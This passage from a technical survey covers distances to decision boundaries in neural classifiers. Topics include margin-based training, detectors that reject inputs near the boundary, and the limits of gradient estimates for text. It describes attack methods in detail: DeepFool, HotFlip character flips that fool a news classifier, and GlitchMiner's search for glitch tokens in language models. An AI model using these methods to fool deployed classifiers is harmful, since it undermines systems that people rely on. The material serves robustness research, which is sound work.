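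Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both kinds of training. Mickisch and colleagues suggest that the training loss moves the boundary towards misclassified images. When the boundary passes one of these images, the network classifies it correctly, but the image is still very close to the boundary, which lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. They think this explains only part of the decline.

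All these distances are upper bounds from DeepFool, a weak search, and how much it overestimates the true distance may change as the boundary changes shape. The large gap between ordinary and adversarial training agrees with results from stronger searches, but the exact shape of the curves is less certain.

### Small margins where the classes differ

A network's distance to its decision boundary can differ by direction. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues built a dataset with 100 input dimensions in which the two classes differed along one direction and every other direction held only noise. They trained a network on it and measured the distance with a version of DeepFool restricted to chosen directions. The median distance was 2.5 along the useful direction, 12.4 in the space at right angles to it, and 102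 in a random three-dimensional subspace of that space. The boundary therefore depended mostly on the direction that separates the classes.

For photographs, nobody knows the useful directions in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the image space by spatial frequency, from broad patches of light and dark to fine pixel-level texture. On ImageNet and on handwritten digits, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were more even across frequencies.

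The architecture could have caused this pattern, so they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. On ImageNet and the digits, the small margins moved to the high frequencies, where the useful information now was. They also trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with the high frequencies removed. Its high-frequency margins became very large, and it lost only about three points of accuracy on the original test images. A network trained on the original images scored 27% on the filtered ones, so it had relied on fine texture even though a network could classify the images nearly as accurately without it.

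Training can also favor a simpler boundary over one with a larger margin. In a second artificial dataset, the classes alternated in bands 10 apart along one direction and differed slightly along another. A curved boundary between the bands would have kept every point about 5 away. But once the difference along the second direction reached about 1, the network switched abruptly to a flat boundary that separated the classes along that direction, which was simpler but much closer to the points.

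Adversarial training changes which features the network uses. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations were almost entirely low-frequency, yet the margins grew most at high frequencies. Even a few adversarial examples can move the boundary. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues replaced 100 CIFAR-10 training images with DeepFool adversarial versions, kept the correct labels and continued training. The boundary around those 100 images moved far away in the direction of the original attack. It changed much less around a set of 1,000 unmodified images.

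### Putting the estimate into the loss

The direct remedy is to train for distance. Elsayed and colleagues put the first-order estimate into a hinge loss. For rival class $j$, with estimated distance $\hat d_j$ from the true class, the loss is

$$\max(0,\ \gamma-\hat d_j),$$

where $\gamma$ is the distance to aim for. They take the sum or the maximum over rivals, and can add the same term for hidden margins.

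The estimated distance to the decision boundary is a fraction with a gradient in its denominator. Reducing the loss exactly would require calculating how each weight affects that gradient, which takes second derivatives and a lot of memory. Elsayed and colleagues recompute the denominator at every step but treat it as a constant when they update the weights. On handwritten digits, this barely affected accuracy. Training took 20% to 60% longer than with the usual cross-entropy loss.

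The shortcut of holding the denominator fixed changes the direction of the updates. Take $g(x)=wx+b$ with $w=2$ and $b=-2$, at the input $x=3$. The score is 4, the slope is 2 and the distance is 2. Raising $w$ slightly increases the distance at a rate of 0.5, but with a fixed denominator the rate appears to be 1.5. Scaling $w$ and $b$ up together doesn't move the boundary, but under the shortcut it appears to increase the distance. Recomputing the denominator at the next step cancels this apparent gain, but the update has already moved the parameters partly in a useless direction.

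The targets were also extreme, with $\gamma$ set to 200 or 1,000 for digits. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as the attack sizes suggest, no two possible images are more than 28 apart in $\ell_2$. In that case, no true $\ell_2$ distance could satisfy the hinge, so in practice the loss pushed the estimate as high as possible.

Elsayed and colleagues tested robustness with the fast gradient sign method and its iterated version. Margin training produced some of its largest gains against adversarial examples made on a different network, which are a weaker test than a direct attack. On digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1, the best margin-trained network kept 90% accuracy against such examples, while the cross-entropy network kept 67%. On ImageNet, under a direct one-step attack of the same size, the best margin-trained network kept 44% accuracy and the cross-entropy network kept 33%.

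The ImageNet result probably reflects a weak attack more than a robust network. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* lists five ImageNet classifiers built for robustness that kept only 25% to 48% accuracy under strong attacks at 4/255. A change of 0.1 is larger than 4/255 on any of the usual pixel scales, and a network without adversarial training is unlikely to have matched those classifiers at a larger radius.

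Jacobian regularization, the gradient penalty of Jakubovitz and Giryes, has a similar weakness. Dividing every logit by ten cuts the squared penalty by a factor of 100 without moving the boundary. Only the ordinary loss counteracts this, because it is lower when the correct class has a large logit.

### Training on the closest boundary point

A search avoids the tangent altogether. Suppose it finds the closest boundary point $x^*$ to an image $x$. A small change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights changes the score difference at $x^*$, and the distance $d$ changes by approximately

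$$\Delta d\ \approx\ \frac{\nabla_\theta\, g(x^*;\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta}{\|\nabla_x\, g(x^*;\theta)\|_q}.$$

The denominator is positive, so any update that raises the correct class's lead at $x^*$ moves the boundary away from $x$. The formula requires no second derivatives, and in the example above, where $x^*$ is 1, it gives the correct rate of 0.5 for $w$.

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which Ding, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2020, finds the smallest change to each image that alters the network's decision, then trains the network to classify the changed image correctly. Standard adversarial training uses one radius for all images, which may be too small for some and far too large for others. MMA training sets the radius for each image according to its distance from the decision boundary.

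Xu, Sun and colleagues (2023) used the same relation in *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* to measure how fast the boundary moves relative to each image. They found that standard adversarial training moves the boundary away from some vulnerable images and towards others. Their method, DyART, prioritizes the images closest to the boundary and uses FAB to find the boundary points.

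*Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* lists both kinds of network among its CIFAR-10 classifiers, with robust accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 under AutoAttack:

| Training | Architecture | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | ResNet-18 | 81.9% | 36.9% |
| Standard adversarial | ResNet-50 | 87.0% | 49.3% |
| MMA | WideResNet-28-4 | 84.4% | 41.4% |
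| DyART | WideResNet-28-10 | 93.7% | 63.9% |
| Wang and colleagues (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Cui and colleagues (2023) | WideResNet-28-10 | 92.2% | 67.7% |

Both methods produced networks that were robust under a strong test. Neither shows a clear advantage over adversarial training that doesn't measure distance, though the networks differ in size and training data. DyART had the highest ordinary accuracy in the table, but its robustness was three to four points lower.

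### Ranking inputs by their logit margin

Searching for the boundary for every new input is slow, so *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* examines when the logit margin can replace the distance. The paper calls a network margin-consistent if the two quantities rank all inputs in the same order. This condition is necessary and sufficient for a threshold on the logit margin to identify the inputs within any given distance of the boundary. If the two quantities rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no threshold can classify both inputs correctly for a radius between their boundary distances.

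Real networks meet the condition only partly. The paper estimated boundary distances with FAB for 47 robustly trained networks and compared them with logit margins. It measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of pairs of inputs in the same order under both measures minus the share in opposite orders. A $\tau$ of 0.75 means that 87.5% of pairs agree.

| Networks | Number | Kendall's $\tau$ |
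|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, DyART | 1 | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$, MMA | 1 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

In the main test, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under $\ell_\infty$, a threshold that caught 95% of the inputs with boundary distances below 8/255 also flagged 12% to 33% of the inputs farther from the boundary. For the two exceptions, it flagged more than 80% of those farther inputs, which makes it nearly useless.

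The two exceptions are the networks whose training enlarged searched distances. Two networks are too few to show that the training method is the cause, and an MMA network trained for $\ell_2$ still reached 0.66, although this was the lowest of its group. Replacing the logit margin with the exact hidden margin at the last layer raised the MMA network's $\tau$ only from 0.28 to 0.32, so the mismatch must arise in earlier layers.

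The paper's hypothesis is that margin consistency holds when the earlier layers roughly preserve distances, up to a constant factor, in the directions that lead to the boundary. A small Lipschitz constant would not be enough, because it only limits how large the logit margin can be at a given boundary distance. An input far from the boundary can still have a small logit margin.

For the two exceptions, training a small extra network to predict boundary distance from the last hidden layer, using 5,000 images whose distances had been found by search, raised $\tau$ from 0.28 to 0.57 in one case and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other. The activations evidently still contained at least some of the information about distance.

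Each network needs its own threshold. For the same radius of 8/255, the logit threshold was 1.2 for one CIFAR-10 network and 11.0 for another. For most of the networks, running the search on about 500 images was enough to set a threshold that gave a fairly close estimate of robust accuracy on all 10,000 test images. These estimates do not certify robustness, and the paper does not settle how well the ranking holds for inputs designed to break it.

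### Rejecting inputs that lie near the boundary

An attacker who changes an image only slightly cannot move it far past the decision boundary. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* to build a detector that refuses to classify suspicious inputs. Suppose the logits have an $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant of $L$, and the attacker moves an image by at most $\varepsilon$. To succeed, the attacker must reduce the original image's logit margin to zero and then create a margin for the wrong class. These two margins sum to at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$, so refusing every input with a logit margin of at most $\sqrt2L\varepsilon$ catches every successful attack within radius $\varepsilon$.

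This rule is the Lipschitz certificate in another form, since it rejects exactly the inputs whose certified radius $M/(\sqrt2L)$ is at most $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues report that on SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network, their rule rejected 31.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.3, while a rule based on SortNet's own certified radii rejected 59.0%. The two rules would reject the same images if they used the same Lipschitz constant, so the difference must come from how each radius was calculated.

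Ordinary networks have no useful global constant, and there the detector estimates one. It takes the received input $z$ and runs a ten-step attack on it, staying within $\varepsilon$, to reach a point $z'$. Let $m(u)$ be the lead at $u$ of the class that the network predicts for $z$. The simpler of two detectors estimates the constant as

$$L'=\frac{m(z)-m(z')}{\sqrt2\,\varepsilon}$$

and refuses the input if $m(z)+m(z')\le\sqrt2L'\varepsilon$. Substituting the first expression into the second cancels $m(z)$ and leaves $m(z')\le0$. The detector refuses an input exactly when its own short attack changes the decision or reaches a tie.

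The test therefore depends on the input's distance to the boundary, not on its logit margin. An adversarial image lies within $\varepsilon$ of the original, which has a different class, so its boundary distance must be less than $\varepsilon$, and a good enough search will find a point on the other side. However, the detector also rejects every clean image from which the search can cross the boundary. For a 16-layer CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, it rejected all the tested adversarial images, but also 29.5% of clean ones at a radius of 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. Adversarial training reduced the share of clean images rejected at 0.5 to 29.8%, and the detector still caught 98.4% of attacks.

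Zhang and colleagues count a refusal as certified if $L'$ is at least the slope that the attack needed between the original and the adversarial image. At a radius of 0.1, 76.4% of the successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network met this condition. A defender can't check the condition in use because it depends on the original image, which they never see. The percentage describes the attacks in the experiment and doesn't guarantee anything about new inputs.

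They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and makes the wrong class's margin as large as possible within the radius. On CIFAR-10 the detector still refused every such image, but the certified share at radius 0.1 fell from 76.4% to 9.0%. A more thorough search for a steep slope raised it to 98.0%, but required more computation and caused slightly more false alarms. On ImageNet at the same radius, 12.6% of the successful attacks got past the simpler detector and 1.0% got past the second, which first moves to a nearby point with a larger margin and measures the slope from there.

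Against the simpler detector, an attacker would do better to look for a misclassified image from which a ten-step search fails to get back across the decision boundary than to seek a large margin. The gradient at such an image might point the wrong way, for example. The margin-maximizing attack does not look for these images, so its low success rate is not strong evidence that the detector would stop an attacker who does. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who exceeds $\varepsilon$.

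### Predicting accuracy on new data

For support vector machines, theory links a large margin to good accuracy on unseen data. Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues looked for a similar link in deep networks in *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (2018). The generalization gap is the difference between a network's accuracy on its training data and on new data. According to Mouton and colleagues, the method applied the first-order estimate at three evenly spaced layers, divided each hidden margin by the total variance of that layer's activations, and fitted a linear regression to a summary of the results. The hidden margins predicted the gap across a set of trained networks.

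Input margins had shown no such link, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that the nearest boundary point is often irrelevant. In pictures of handwritten digits, for example, an adversarial change may brighten the pixels at the edge, but those pixels are black in every real test image. The distance to the boundary in that direction therefore shouldn't affect test accuracy.

They therefore limited the search to the directions in which the training images vary most, the first few principal components. If the rows of $P$ are these components, the constrained first-order estimate is

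$$\frac{f_i(x)-f_j(x)}{\|P\,(\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_j(x))\|_2}.$$

The constrained estimate can't be smaller than the unconstrained one for the same rival class, because its denominator includes only part of the gradient. For a score of 25 with gradient (3, 4), the distance is 25/5, or 5, if both coordinates may change, and 25/3, or about 8.3, if only the first may change. Mouton and colleagues repeated the step, as DeepFool does, using only three to eight components, and averaged the distances over up to 5,000 correctly classified training images.

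Their test used 550 networks from a 2020 competition on predicting generalization. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between average margin and test accuracy within each group of networks.

| Training data | Constrained input margin | Input margin | Hidden margin, first layer | Hidden margin, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| House numbers | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
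| CINIC-10, with batch normalization | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| CINIC-10, without | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Pets | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

Constraining the margin to components of lower and lower variance steadily reduced the correlation in the two groups examined and eventually made it negative. Hidden margins did better on both CINIC-10 groups, but unlike input margins, they depend on the choice of layer.

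On several datasets, the relationship between constrained margin and test accuracy differed for shallow and deep networks, so networks with the same margin could have different test accuracies. The constrained margin is therefore most useful for comparing networks of equal depth.

Mouton and colleagues' explanation also seems to conflict with the frequency experiments. They think the nearest boundary points lie in directions of little use for the task, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks form close boundaries along features that separate the training classes. Both can be right if some of those features vary little between images. Fine texture in CIFAR-10 fits that description, because the network used it but lost very little accuracy when trained without it.

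Enlarging a margin that predicts accuracy does not necessarily improve accuracy. With the full, correctly labelled training sets, Elsayed and colleagues' loss enlarged the estimated distances but gave the same test accuracy as cross-entropy, at 99.4% on digits, around 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. The loss did improve accuracy when many labels were wrong or training examples were few. With 80% of the digit labels wrong, accuracy was 96.4%, compared with 93.9% for cross-entropy, and with only 68 training digits the gain was about 3.7 points. When Mouton and colleagues proposed the constrained margin as a training objective, nobody had yet trained networks to enlarge it.

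## First-order estimates on token inputs

The input to a text classifier, such as a spam filter, can change only by whole characters or words. The network still computes with continuous numbers, so it has a gradient and the first-order formula gives a distance. However, most of the changes within that distance don't correspond to any text a person could type.

### From text to vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be characters, pieces of words or whole words from a fixed vocabulary. FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral, has a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. The simplest way to represent a token as numbers is a one-hot vector, which has one coordinate for each vocabulary entry, with a 1 in the token's coordinate and 0 everywhere else.

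The network's first layer stores a learned vector, called an embedding, for each token. If $x$ is the one-hot vector for the input token and $e_b$ is the embedding of token $b$, the layer computes $\sum_b x_b e_b$, which equals the input token's embedding. The later layers can take any vector of the same dimension as input, but in FinBERT only 30,522 of these vectors represent tokens.

### Predicting the effect of a substitution

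Let $g$ be the lead of the predicted class over a rival, and let $\nabla_i g$ be its gradient with respect to the embedding at position $i$. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ at that position moves the embedding by $e_b-e_a$, so the tangent predicts that $g$ changes by

$$\nabla_i g\cdot(e_b-e_a).$$

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this score, written in one-hot coordinates, to attack text classifiers, with the training loss in place of $g$. The swap lowers coordinate $a$ from 1 to 0 and raises coordinate $b$ from 0 to 1, so the predicted change is the slope in coordinate $b$ minus the slope in coordinate $a$. By the chain rule, the slope in coordinate $b$ is $\nabla_i g\cdot e_b$, so the two versions are the same.

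The score is closely related to the first-order distance $\hat d=g/\|\nabla_i g\|_2$. The linear approximation predicts a flip if the step from $e_a$ to $e_b$ covers at least $\hat d$ in the direction opposite to the gradient, so it never predicts a flip for a token less than $\hat d$ from $e_a$.

First-order estimates are attractive because they take little computation. In a sentence of 20 tokens, FinBERT's vocabulary allows 610,420 single-token substitutions. One forward pass, one backward pass and a matrix multiplication estimate the effects of all of them, while computing the exact effects would take a forward pass for each. Researchers still use the formula. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) uses it to choose word swaps that stop models from learning from personal text, and *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tries using it to make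 a model's written reasoning less useful for training a copy.

Ebrahimi and colleagues tested their attack on a network that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four topics. The attack could change up to 10% of the characters, and it kept the ten most promising partial attacks at each stage. For more than 90% of the articles, it made the network choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence. When the attack only needed confidence above 50%, it changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the network's prediction from World, with 57% confidence, to Science/Technology, with 95% confidence.

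The score finds damaging token changes. This requires less accuracy than predicting how much damage each change does, because an attack needs only a few good candidates near the top of the ranked list.

### An exact distance and two wrong predictions

Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, the score is $g(e)=e_1+2e_2^3-0.5$, and the current token is at (1, 0). The score there is 0.5 and the gradient is (1, 0), so the first-order estimate of the $\ell_2$ distance to the decision boundary is 0.5.

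This happens to be exact. A boundary point with second coordinate $t$ has first coordinate $0.5-2t^3$, and its squared distance from (1, 0) is

$$0.25+t^2\,(1+2t+4t^4).$$

The bracket is never less than 0.25, so the closest boundary point has $t=0$. It is (0.5, 0), at distance 0.5.

If the vocabulary has no token at (0.5, 0), no text can reach that point. Suppose the only other tokens are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1).

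| Replacement token | Step | Predicted score | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 | −1 + 2 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| (1, −1) | (0, −1) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 1 − 2 − 0.5 = −1.5 |

The tangent's predictions are wrong for both tokens. The first token leaves the score unchanged instead of flipping the decision, and the second flips the decision instead of having no effect. The closest replacement that flips the decision is at distance 1, twice the boundary distance.

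Adding a second-order term would not change the estimate, because every second derivative of $g$ is zero at (1, 0). The cubic term matters only at distances as large as those to the other tokens.

### Token steps are long

A first-order estimate ignores curvature, and the resulting error can grow with the square of the step size. An attacker on images can keep this error small by taking arbitrarily small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. An attacker on text has to replace one token with another, so a step can't be smaller than the distance from the current token's embedding to the nearest other embedding in the vocabulary.

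The one-hot vectors of any two different tokens are $\sqrt2$ apart, whatever the tokens mean. Embeddings can put similar words closer together, but replacing a word with a similar one can still be a large step. When Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a word-level classifier of film reviews, they allowed a swap only if the cosine similarity of the two embeddings was above 0.8. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 are 0.63 times that length apart.

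They also required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original word, and they did not replace function words. Under these rules, swaps of one or two words fooled the classifier on only 41 reviews, 2% of those it had classified correctly. The experiment can't show whether few acceptable swaps flip the decision or the score failed to find them.

### Pixels are discrete too

Like tokens, 8-bit colour values are discrete, but this rarely matters because the levels are only 1/255 apart. An attacker can treat the pixels as continuous, find a perturbation and round the result, which moves each value by at most half a level. That is a sixteenth of an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255, and on most networks the gradient hardly changes over that distance.

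Whether a grid is fine enough to ignore depends on the distance being measured. The ResNet-56 described at the start had a boundary within 0.07 of one photograph in $\ell_2$. Spread evenly over 3,072 colour values, a change of that size is about a third of a level each, and rounding would restore the original photograph. The attacker would have to use a slightly larger change or concentrate it on fewer values. This is always possible with pixels, since each value has a neighbour one level up or down. A vocabulary has no such levels, and the nearest token in the direction of the gradient may still be far from the line along which the gradient points.

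### The nearest boundary point is usually no token

A vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so the closest boundary point is almost never a token. Rounding the perturbed embedding to the nearest token often undoes the attack. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) describes a test that mapped each perturbed embedding to the vocabulary token with the highest cosine similarity. The recovered tokens were unchanged, even though the perturbations had changed the embeddings substantially.

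Freely adjustable input vectors can also produce effects that are hard to match by searching over tokens. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) looks for 20 tokens to append to a prompt so that a model's activations approach a target, here one that makes it answer in German. With 20 free vectors in place of the tokens, two small models answered in German on 97% and 93% of 30 prompts. The search over real tokens did worse, possibly because no 20 tokens work as well or because the search missed them.

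Results from training point the same way. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier in several ways and then attacked each version with character substitutions:

| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.2% |
| With worst-case noise added to the embeddings | 87.4% |
| With random character changes | 95.6% |
| With substitutions chosen by gradient | 69.3% |

Robustness to small changes in the embeddings gave only modest protection against real substitutions. However, the comparison favours the last method, because its training used the same kind of change as the attack.

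### Changes at several positions interact

The first-order prediction of the change in score from several substitutions at once is the sum of the predictions for each substitution. Suppose a classifier represents "the film is good" with two numbers, $u$ and $v$, where $u$ is 1 for "is" and −1 for "isn't", and $v$ is 1 for "good" and −1 for "bad". If the score is $uv$, the original sentence has a score of 1 and a gradient of (1, 1).

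The tangent correctly predicts that either swap alone changes the score by −2, to −1. For both swaps together it predicts −3, but the actual score for "the film isn't bad" is $(-1)(-1)=1$, the same as at the start. The prediction fails because the first swap reverses the effect of the second. The length of the steps is not the cause, because the score is linear in each word separately.

HotFlip corrects for this by recomputing the gradient after each change. After "good" becomes "bad", the gradient is (−1, 1), and the tangent correctly predicts that "isn't" would bring the score back up to 1. Each change requires another forward and backward pass. To save time during training, Ebrahimi and colleagues instead used a single gradient to choose the best-scoring flips, enough to alter 20% of the characters, and made them all at once.

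Interaction between positions also limits any distance measured by moving one position while holding the others fixed. In *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, Du and Ma (2026) studied models that generate a sequence of continuous vectors and then decode them into tokens. They perturbed all but eight vectors in each sequence. At one perturbation strength, the decoded token changed at 1.1% to 2.4% of the unperturbed positions, depending on the model. The vectors at those positions had not moved, so a robustness radius around each one would not have reflected these changes.

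### Insertions and deletions have no gradient

A gradient describes how a function's value changes when its existing input coordinates move slightly. Inserting a token adds coordinates and deleting one removes them, so neither edit is a small change to the existing coordinates.

Ebrahimi and colleagues handle insertions by giving each word a fixed number of character slots, with blanks at the end, so that an insertion becomes a series of substitutions. Turning "cat" into "chat" changes the second slot from "a" to "h", the third from "t" to "a" and the fourth from blank to "t". The predicted effect is the sum of three terms, each computed as if the other two slots had not changed, so even one inserted letter introduces the interaction error.

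A chain of $N$ substitutions is a vector of length $\sqrt{2N}$ in one-hot space, or about 2.45 when $N = 3$. The search divides the predicted change by this length, so it ranks edits by predicted change per unit of distance. In the experiments, the attack used substitutions about 80% of the time, and deletions twice as often as insertions.

Another way to imitate a deletion is to swap in a token that carries little meaning. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, estimate in this way how much each token of a written solution contributes to the score that a reward model gives it. They use these estimates to train language models on mathematics, and compared four neutral replacements by the accuracy of the trained model:

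| Replacement | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Padding token | 53.8% |
| Mean of all embeddings | 52.5% |
| All-zero vector | 51.4% |
| Token that marks the end of a turn | 50.3% |

They suggest that the first-order estimate may be less reliable for the mean and the zero vector because the reward model was never trained on such inputs. That is plausible, but accuracy after training is a very indirect test of it. The four replacements may instead differ in their actual effects on the reward, and an exact calculation would also show those differences.

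### Which bounds carry over to text

Token substitutions are a subset of the possible changes to the embeddings, so the smallest substitution that flips a decision is at least as large as the smallest embedding change that does. A lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary in embedding space therefore also holds for substitutions, but an upper bound may not.

If a certificate proves that no embedding change with $\ell_2$ norm below $r$ alters the decision, then replacing token $a$ with token $b$ cannot alter it when $\|e_b-e_a\|_2<r$. For substitutions at several positions, the squared $\ell_2$ norms of the embedding changes must sum to less than $r^2$. The certificate can come from a Lipschitz constant or a verifier, as long as it covers every position that changes.

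The guarantee is often too small to be useful because it also has to hold against every vector between the tokens. In the two-coordinate example, the best possible certificate is 0.5 and the nearest other token is at distance 1, so the certificate is correct but does not rule out any substitutions. It also does not cover insertions and deletions, which certificates stated in edit distance cover directly.

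An adversarial embedding shows only that the boundary is near in embedding space. It gives no upper bound on how much a text must change to cross the boundary until someone finds actual tokens that cross it.

A first-order estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, even in embedding space, so it guarantees nothing about tokens. Du and Ma estimated a radius for their decoder by dividing a margin by a local sensitivity, and found that some perturbations inside that radius changed the decoder's choice. They treat the estimate as a diagnostic rather than a certificate.

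### Checking the candidates

Most attacks on text don't rely on the predicted change itself. The survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) contrasts slow, exact scoring with fast, gradient-based scoring, and describes a hybrid that uses the gradient to shortlist candidates and then computes the real loss for each. *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) uses this hybrid with 50 tokens per position because the first-order approximation is imperfect. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) still uses a shortlist of 50, and pairs each accepted substitution with a random token at the same position to measure how much the gradient adds.

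For the 20-token sentence, 50 candidates per position take 1,000 forward passes instead of 610,420. The shortlist removes false alarms like the token at (−1, 1), but it helps much less with tokens like the one at (1, −1). A token for which the tangent predicts no change would rank somewhere in the middle of 30,000 candidates, so a list of 50 would leave it out.

### Predicted and actual change

The most detailed measurements on a text classifier concern blended tokens and whole paraphrases, not single substitutions. In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) applied the first-order estimate to FinBERT. Their norm measures how far a change moves the sentence's embedding in a second model, Sentence-BERT, as a rough gauge of how much the meaning changes.

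In one test, each position held a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the weights were moved in the direction that was worst according to the tangent. On average, the predicted change in score closely matched the actual change for moves up to about 0.03. For larger moves, the actual change was smaller than predicted because a blend can't move outside the region that the tokens span. Real paraphrases of the same kind of sentence were all at least about 0.25 away. However, the starting blend gave the original token a weight of only 42%, so the range of close agreement could be different around an actual sentence.

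A second test used up to 40 generated paraphrases for each of 185 sentences. At the largest sizes considered, the linear model classed about 97% of the sentences as flippable, while the paraphrases flipped about 39%. Error in the linear approximation explains only part of this gap, because the linear model also allows any weighted combination of the paraphrases' effects, and most combinations don't correspond to a sentence.

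The estimate was better at ranking sentences. Its rank correlation with the distance to the closest paraphrase that flipped the decision was 0.58. When one sentence had a flip within the median budget and another did not, the estimate ordered them correctly 91% of the time. It was also smaller than the distance to the closest paraphrase that flipped the decision for every sentence, although this is not guaranteed.

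First-order predictions can hold over long steps if the change is simple. To find which tokens in a model's written reasoning matter for its answer, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, scaled the activation vector $h$ of one token at one layer to $(1-\varepsilon)h$ and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. The first-order estimate predicts a fall proportional to $\varepsilon$. On eight solutions to school mathematics problems, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the median fall was within about 10% of the prediction.

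That median covers only the quarter of token-and-layer combinations with the largest effects, and individual errors could be much bigger. Scaling also moves the vector in a straight line towards zero, whereas a substitution replaces it with a different vector in an unrelated direction.

The estimates and the exact calculations partly agreed on which tokens ranked highest. When each list contained the top 30% of tokens, the lists shared 72% of their entries for removing a token's activation and 68% for copying a token's activation into another position, which is more like a substitution. Random lists of that size would share 30% on average. The estimates are useful for choosing tokens, but more than a quarter of the tokens they select are missing from the exact list.

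### Scoring only nearby tokens

Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, blame the inaccuracy of gradient scores on distant tokens and propose to score only near ones. Their target is glitch tokens, vocabulary entries that a language model handles erratically, often because its training data seldom contained them. A model asked to repeat a glitch token typically fails. The search looks for tokens that make the model very uncertain about what comes next, as measured by the entropy of its predictions:

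1. Start from one token and compute the entropy and its gradient.
2. Find the 32 tokens with the nearest embeddings and estimate the entropy of each from the tangent.
3. Compute the true entropy for the eight with the highest estimates.
4. Move to the best of the eight and repeat.

In the two-coordinate example, a token at (0.7, 0.2) would be 0.36 away from the current one. The tangent predicts a score of 0.2 there, and the actual score is 0.216, so the prediction is much more accurate than for the two distant tokens.

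Across ten language models, the first 1,000 tokens that GlitchMiner selected included 612 glitch tokens on average, 10.5% more than the best earlier method found. The earlier methods look for unusual patterns in the embeddings, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of searching close to the current token. Wu and colleagues also say that an earlier attack, AutoPrompt, predicts better than HotFlip because it uses embedding gradients instead of one-hot gradients. By the chain rule, the two kinds of gradient give identical scores, so any advantage must come from AutoPrompt checking several candidates.

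If a token has no close neighbours, even the 32 nearest tokens may be too far away for the tangent to give a good estimate. Restricting the search can also miss tokens that matter for measuring robustness. The token at (1, −1) flips the decision, but a search confined to closer tokens would not consider it. The restriction is acceptable in GlitchMiner because its search can move through the whole vocabulary, one neighbourhood at a time, but an attacker who has to preserve the meaning of a sentence can't search that freely.

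### When continuous and discrete search agree

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give a condition under which a search over finitely many texts does nearly as well as a search over all continuous changes. Let $\eta$ be the largest change allowed, and let $G$ be the dual norm of the gradient. In the linear model, the best continuous change lowers the score by $\eta G$. Now suppose that every point within $\eta-\delta$ of the original has a candidate text within $\delta$ of it. Then some candidate lowers the score by at least

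$$(\eta-2\delta)\,G.$$

The best continuous change of size $\eta-\delta$ lowers the score by $(\eta-\delta)G$. Some candidate lies within $\delta$ of the resulting point, so it is within the allowed $\eta$ and lowers the score by at least $(\eta-2\delta)G$. If $\delta$ is a twentieth of $\eta$, the discrete search achieves at least 90% of the continuous optimum, and a failed search rules out any successful continuous change of size up to $0.9\eta$. These bounds hold within the linear model and don't include the curvature error.

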